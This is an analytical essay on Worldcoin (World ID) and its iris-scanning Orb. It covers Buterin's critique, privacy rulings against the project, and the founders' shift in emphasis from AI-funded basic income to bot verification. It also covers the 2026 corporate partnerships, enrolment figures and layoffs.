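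A fair vote requires more than a count of unique people. National elections also depend on citizenship, age and place of residence, which a World ID is designed to conceal. A global vote on AI would avoid that problem, but its voters would be only the people who had chosen to visit an Orb. TIME's reporter found that most of those who did so in central Seoul described themselves as cryptocurrency enthusiasts. Rented IDs would also do more damage in a vote than in a basic income scheme. Rented votes can decide an election, whereas renting out a day's basic income, as Buterin says, costs only that day's payment.

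In finance, Blania mentioned loans to people who cannot pledge assets worth the full amount. A lasting credential would help a lender refuse someone who defaulted and came back with a new account, but the lender would not learn from it what the borrower earns. Blania also hoped that Worldcoin might become "some kind of digital reserve currency", which looks unlikely given the token's later price. He said Argentines, who were living with very high inflation, were excited about the wallet rather than proof of personhood, while people in the United States and Europe were more interested in the identity system.

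### Access, control and fake people

Buterin's concerns about Worldcoin were access, centralisation, security and privacy. On access, he doubted that there could ever be an Orb within five kilometres of everyone. Blania estimated that verifying one person cost $6 and said the project's tokens would in effect pay for it. Verifying 8.2 billion people at that price would cost about $49 billion, about twenty times the value of all 10 billion tokens at their April 2026 price.

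Buterin was more worried about centralisation. Whoever makes the Orbs could build in a back door and create any number of fake people, and outsiders could not detect the back door by looking at a finished device. Blania's answer was to publish the designs, pay independent firms to inspect Orbs around the world, and cancel any IDs that came from a bad one. In late 2023 the company had not yet published the designs for the hardware most important for security. Inspections would help, but Buterin compared them to nuclear inspections, which suggests they would take a lot of effort. Adding manufacturers would reduce the company's power but give attackers more factories to corrupt.

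Blania said attempts to fool the Orb had been cruder than he expected and included people holding up dogs. He thought attackers would improve as the credential became more valuable. Buterin expected that someone would eventually make an artificial person good enough to pass, but he thought cheats had little reason to bother yet because hiring real people was so cheap.

### Privacy and deletion

Buterin thought the iris codes exposed little compared with what street cameras collect. Anyone who photographed a person's iris could check whether that person had enrolled, and the codes might reveal some medical information. He suggested splitting the data among several parties so that none could read it alone, and the company later adopted such a system.

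TIME's reporter also found that users cannot fully delete their data. Tools for Humanity will delete the iris code on a user's phone, but it keeps the codes derived from it, so an Orb would still recognise that person on a second visit. Damien Kieran, the company's chief privacy officer, replied that full deletion would defeat the purpose, because people could delete their records after a website banned them and return with a new ID, or collect their tokens repeatedly. He also argued that the remaining codes are anonymous and so are no longer personal data.

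Kieran is right about the consequences of deletion. But the codes are useful only because they let the system recognise the same person again, so it is odd to call them anonymous. People cannot fully reverse their enrolment, and they ought to learn that before looking into the Orb.

#### What regulators and courts decided

The data protection authority in Bavaria, where the company has its European base, ordered it in December 2024 to let people delete their iris data completely. The company appealed, and by the time of TIME's 2025 report the regulator was reassessing its decision.

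Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had gone further in May 2024 and told Worldcoin to stop collecting iris and face images there. The commissioner found the collection excessive, partly because staff beside an Orb could see that a visitor was human. They could not see whether the visitor had already enrolled elsewhere, though, which is what the iris code is meant to check. The commissioner also objected to Worldcoin keeping images for up to ten years to train AI models, and that objection is harder to answer.

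In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. The court found that the company had not properly assessed the risks beforehand and had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The National Privacy Commission of the Philippines ordered a halt later that year, also finding that payment had undermined free consent. The two decisions threaten World's recruitment as well as its handling of data, because it uses the token grant to recruit people.

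In April 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren't buying it* still listed Germany, Hong Kong and Kenya among the places with bans or enforcement action, along with Spain, Portugal, Brazil and South Korea. Not all of these measures closed the project down. In June, Birchall (2026) reported in *How to save the internet* that shoppers could find Orbs in European cities, including some in Germany.

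### The charge that Altman sells the cure

Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) accuses Altman of "creating the problem, selling the solution". OpenAI makes tools that can produce convincing fake people, and Altman also chairs a company that offers to identify the real ones. TIME called the problem "partly of Altman's own making", and Birchall noted that OpenAI had just released a more convincing image generator, which probably enlarged the market for the Orb.

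When TIME asked Altman about AI making it harder to trust people online, he rejected the framing. "It's not like, 'Oh, we've got to avoid the bot overrun' or whatever," he said, adding that he cared more about the good the project could create. His answer avoids the charge and fits poorly with his statement on stage that the project began from a need to authenticate humans "in the age of AGI". Blania faced a milder version of the question at OpenAI in 2023 and replied that the benefits of AI far outweigh Twitter's bot problem. That may be true, but it does little to settle who should profit from dealing with the bots.

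Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, told Birchall that companies would soon be "inoculating their workforce against the bot disease" with verified identities. He said that identity infrastructure should not belong only to governments or large technology companies, and that World had to become a decentralised protocol "that belongs to everyone". This would be a good answer if World were already decentralised, but it is not. Until it is, Altman benefits if people fear bots enough to enrol.

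The bot problem would exist without OpenAI, because other companies' models can run fake accounts too. But the conflict of interest is a reason to look for support from people with nothing to gain from WLD. Much of that support, including Buterin's essay and *Personhood credentials*, is for proof of personhood in general, not for making the Orb its only source.

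## How the public case moved from basic income to bots

Altman and Blania never announced a change of argument. Altman opened with basic income in June 2021. In their 2023 statements, the founders still mentioned it alongside bots but listed it last, and by the spring of 2025 Blania had stopped bringing it up.

### The launch letter and Blania's timetable

In the letter Worldcoin published for its launch in July 2023, the founders listed four hopes for the project. It might "drastically increase economic opportunity", offer a reliable way to tell humans from AI online, and make global democratic processes possible. They promised very little about the fourth, saying only that the project might "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI".

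Sharing wealth was still an important part of the case. The founders ended the letter by calling the search for ways to share "the coming technological prosperity" a critical challenge of our time. That year Tools for Humanity also said that basic income would "play an increasingly vital role" as AI advanced, according to TIME. The word "eventually" may not deserve much weight. Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, quoted a nearly identical list from the company that same week in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, and that list lacks the word.

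Blania gave a timeline for the aims a few months later, in his talk at OpenAI. Over the next two years, he said, "the narrative you will see emerging" would be about checking that users of online services are human. Public control of AI systems would follow in the medium term, then small experiments with basic income and, at some point, a global one. He was forecasting what people would hear about Worldcoin as well as what it would do, so he expected at least part of the later change in emphasis. Basic income came last on this schedule, but when the interviewer asked why Worldcoin existed, the first reason he gave was sharing the wealth from AI.

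### Dropping basic income in 2025

By the spring of 2025, basic income was no longer on the schedule either. Blania told TIME that he had recently "made the decision to stop talking" about it at Tools for Humanity. He now called it "one potential answer" and said that another was giving people the latest AI models to help them learn faster. Altman, who had already floated the idea of sharing out computing power, said, "I still don't know what the right answer is," though he still believed that society should distribute resources better.

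Blania and Altman talked about bots differently, though. Blania predicted that the internet would "change very drastically" within 12 to 24 months and said, "So we have to succeed, or I'm not sure what else would happen." In the same article, Altman dismissed the "bot overrun". But on stage at the American launch a few days later, he also spoke of the need to authenticate humans so that they "stayed special and central".

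The company planned to install up to 7,500 Orbs across the United States within a year, starting with six cities. Staff running the Orbs abroad also used the bot argument. TIME's reporter heard an attendant above a restaurant outside Seoul tell a group of elderly Koreans that nobody could tell AI from humans any more, and that "humans have irises, but AI doesn't". One woman then looked into an Orb and received tokens worth about $54.

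### Dating apps, concerts and video calls

World's "Lift Off" event in San Francisco on 17 April 2026 was almost entirely about verification. Altman told the crowd that powerful AI was close and was "doing a lot of wonderful things", as quoted in *Sam Altman's project World looks to scale its human verification empire* (2026). He added that "there's going to be more stuff generated by AI than by humans". This was closer to the warning he had declined to give TIME a year earlier, although he still put the benefits first.

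Most of the news that night concerned other companies' products. Tinder would show a badge on the profiles of users with a World ID, after a trial in Japan. Zoom would let hosts require verification before a call, Docusign would offer it for signing contracts, and Reddit had begun testing it as a defense against bots, according to Hoodline's *Stare Into Sam Altman's Eyeball Orb or Get Ghosted on Tinder* (2026). A tool called Concert Kit would reserve tickets for verified humans and would first be tested on a Bruno Mars tour. Tiago Sada, the company's chief product officer, said in WIRED's *Gazing Into Sam Altman’s Orb Now Proves You’re Human on Tinder* that partnerships with large platforms were key to making World mainstream.

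World still gave new users tokens for joining, along with trial subscriptions to Netflix and Apple TV, and Tinder gave verified users five free "boosts" that show their profile to more people. But a World ID now had some uses after the sign-up bonus was gone.

In October 2026 World turned to employers and financial firms. Blania presented a set of identity products for banks at the Money20/20 conference, and on 18 October the Zoom feature became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers. To promote it, World cited the case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the check works. The system compares the face photograph that the Orb took at enrolment, a new selfie, and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match,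 everyone on the call sees a badge on that person's picture. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days.

A fraudster using a deepfake of a finance director would fail this test because the face on the video would not match the fraudster's own enrolment photograph. The iris photographs were meant to establish that each person holds only one World ID, which makes no difference on such a call. An employer could also take its own reference photographs of staff. World is more useful for calls between companies that don't hold pictures of each other's staff. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, notes that firms can keep the requirement for sensitive calls. A badge that lasts 30 days also gives much weaker protection than one that lasts for a single meeting, since a thief who got into the account in the meantime might be able to use it.

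### Enrolment, layoffs and funding

None of these arguments has brought people in at anything like the pace the company hoped for.

| Date | People enrolled | Projection or goal at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | About 130,000 | More than a billion within two years, on a chart the company called a thought experiment |
| Late 2023 | 2.3 million | "A couple million" joining every week by the next year |
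| May 2025 | About 12 million | 50 million by the end of 2025 |
| April 2026 | About 17.9 million | A billion |

To reach 50 million people by the end of 2025, World would have had to enrol more than a million a week from May onward. It averaged about 117,000 a week over the year to April 2026, slightly fewer than its average of about 125,000 between late 2023 and the American launch. At 117,000 a week, it would reach 50 million in 2031 and a billion in about 160 years.

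Only around 1.1 million of the 17.9 million were in North America, Hoodline reported. That is a poor result for the bot argument, which should have worked well there, since Blania had told the OpenAI audience that proof of personhood interested Americans and Europeans more than the financial side did. But the low number may also reflect limited access, because most Americans lived far from an Orb and could not claim the token until May 2025. Gil (2026), in *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup*, points to the journey as part of the problem. People have to travel to a particular place to get something that few websites ask for.

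Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, told staff on 8 June 2026 that it was cutting jobs as it entered "the next step of our company strategy". It did not say how many. Several senior people had already left, including the chief information security officer, Adrian Ludwig, and Damien Kieran, who had defended the company's refusal to delete the codes derived from people's irises. Gil reports that a former employee partly blamed the company's culture and leadership for the departures.

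Six weeks later the World Foundation raised $52.5 million by selling WLD to investors. The buyers cannot resell the tokens for a set period, and the money was to help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) also lists AI agents among the intended users. A similar sale in May 2025 had raised $135 million. In 2021 the founders had presented the token as a currency to give to everyone on Earth, and by 2026 they were also selling it to fund an identity business.

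### Two accounts of 2019

If Altman was worried about bots from the beginning, the later emphasis on them is a return to the original idea. The founders' recollections do not show whether he was.

Blania told the OpenAI audience in 2023 that the project had started from "two big premises". The first was that advanced AI was coming, so somebody had to build a way to share its wealth with everyone. The second was that decentralised finance could free many people if it reached enough of them. Altman had written the idea up in two or three pages. The founders spent much of the first year comparing ways to count each new user only once before turning to orbs, which Blania called "the last thing we planned to do". He mentioned dealing with Twitter's bots as another application.

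TIME gives a different account, in which Altman reasoned in 2019 that AI would become so human-like that people could no longer tell whether a real person was behind what they read, saw or heard online, and that the internet would need a layer of human verification. He told Blania he was certain of this, and also that cryptocurrency was important and that any crypto network needed to be very large. According to TIME, he also expected mass unemployment and saw that an AI might pose as a human to take someone's share of a basic income.

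Both versions include AI and cryptocurrency, but they differ on which consequence of AI mattered more. The documents from 2021 fit Blania's version better. Altman talked to Bloomberg about redistribution that June, and the technical paper in October was about launching a currency and treated bots mostly as a way to cheat, since they might claim coins meant for humans. Altman could still have foreseen the problem of bots without mentioning it, because a start-up launching a currency in 2021 had little to gain by leading with a problem most people had not noticed. His original memo would be better evidence than either recollection, because both date from after ChatGPT's release.

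Blania's account of being mocked has also changed. In 2023 he said people used to make fun of the idea of sharing AI's wealth. In 2025 he told TIME that people had called the founders "very stupid or crazy or insane" until ChatGPT came out, which TIME took to refer to the plan for a proof-of-humanity network.

### Why the emphasis changed

Writing in Citation Needed in 2023, White attributed the change to fashion. She wrote that Worldcoin had seemed most interested in redistributing wealth, then in bringing new users to cryptocurrency while it was booming, and then in AI "now that AI is the hot big thing". She suggested that the focus might change again within a month or two. Blania attributes the change to ChatGPT, which he says let outsiders see what the founders had already seen.

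The timing fits both explanations, because ChatGPT made AI fashionable and convincing bots cheap in the same few months. The founders would have talked more about bots in 2023 whether they were being opportunistic or had foreseen the problem. Their statements before ChatGPT are more useful evidence, and they support White's account about bots but not about AI in general. Altman published his plan to tax and share the wealth from AI 20 months before ChatGPT, when few people were asking for one. White's first two stages are also hard to separate, because Altman's remarks on redistribution and the currency launch were only four months apart and the project had a token throughout.

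Basic income was still topical when it disappeared from the public case. AI was an even bigger subject in 2025 than in 2023, and the income was supposed to come from AI profits. Politics may better explain the change. Blania told the OpenAI audience that, outside rooms like that one, basic income reminds people of political arguments over redistribution and "rubs people a little bit the wrong way". He stopped talking about it at around the time the company was preparing to enter the United States, which he said the Trump administration had made possible by relaxing the rules on cryptocurrency. Weeks before the launch, he attended a dinner with the president that cost $1 million a head. The timing fits a political explanation, but neither founder has given that as the reason, and their doubts about cash payments may have been enough.

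The WLD token's collapse came too late to have started the change, since the token peaked in March 2024, months after Blania had put the human check first and basic income last. Its fall probably made the coin harder to talk about. Torpey warned in 2021 that recipients would sell their coins at once, and called the giveaway "a game of hot potato". He finds that the company now says less about the coin and more about World ID. In October 2026 he put the token about 95 per cent below its peak.

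The need for revenue explains the events of 2026 best. People who receive a basic income don't pay for it, but a dating app or a bank that is losing money to fraud might pay for verification. TIME noted that Tools for Humanity could charge platforms that use World ID. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports that the company, valued at around $2.5 billion, has struggled to show how the Orb can earn sustainable revenue and is pushing harder for corporate deals. The layoffs, the new strategy and the offer to banks all came within five months. Blania was already talking to possible corporate users in 2023, so the company may have had this motive for years before it became urgent.

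It is less clear whether the customers exist. World named no bank as a customer in October, and two of its five launch partners for the Zoom feature have a stake in World's success: Pantera Capital led the July token sale, and Bain Capital's crypto arm bought WLD both then and in 2025. Owning the token gives these firms a reason to try the product that ordinary employers don't have.

Altman's job at OpenAI may explain his choice of words. OpenAI sells AI agents, which would be less useful on an internet that admitted only humans. When TIME asked why people should trust him, he brought up AI systems that pretend to be human and the need to know "what is really human-authorized versus not". That phrase can easily include software acting on someone's behalf. At Lift Off a year later, World was working with Shopify and the web company Vercel on what it calls "human-backed agents". This suits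 OpenAI very well, but it would also suit any identity company whose customers wanted to block spam without turning away shoppers who send an agent, so World might well have made the same move under a different chairman.
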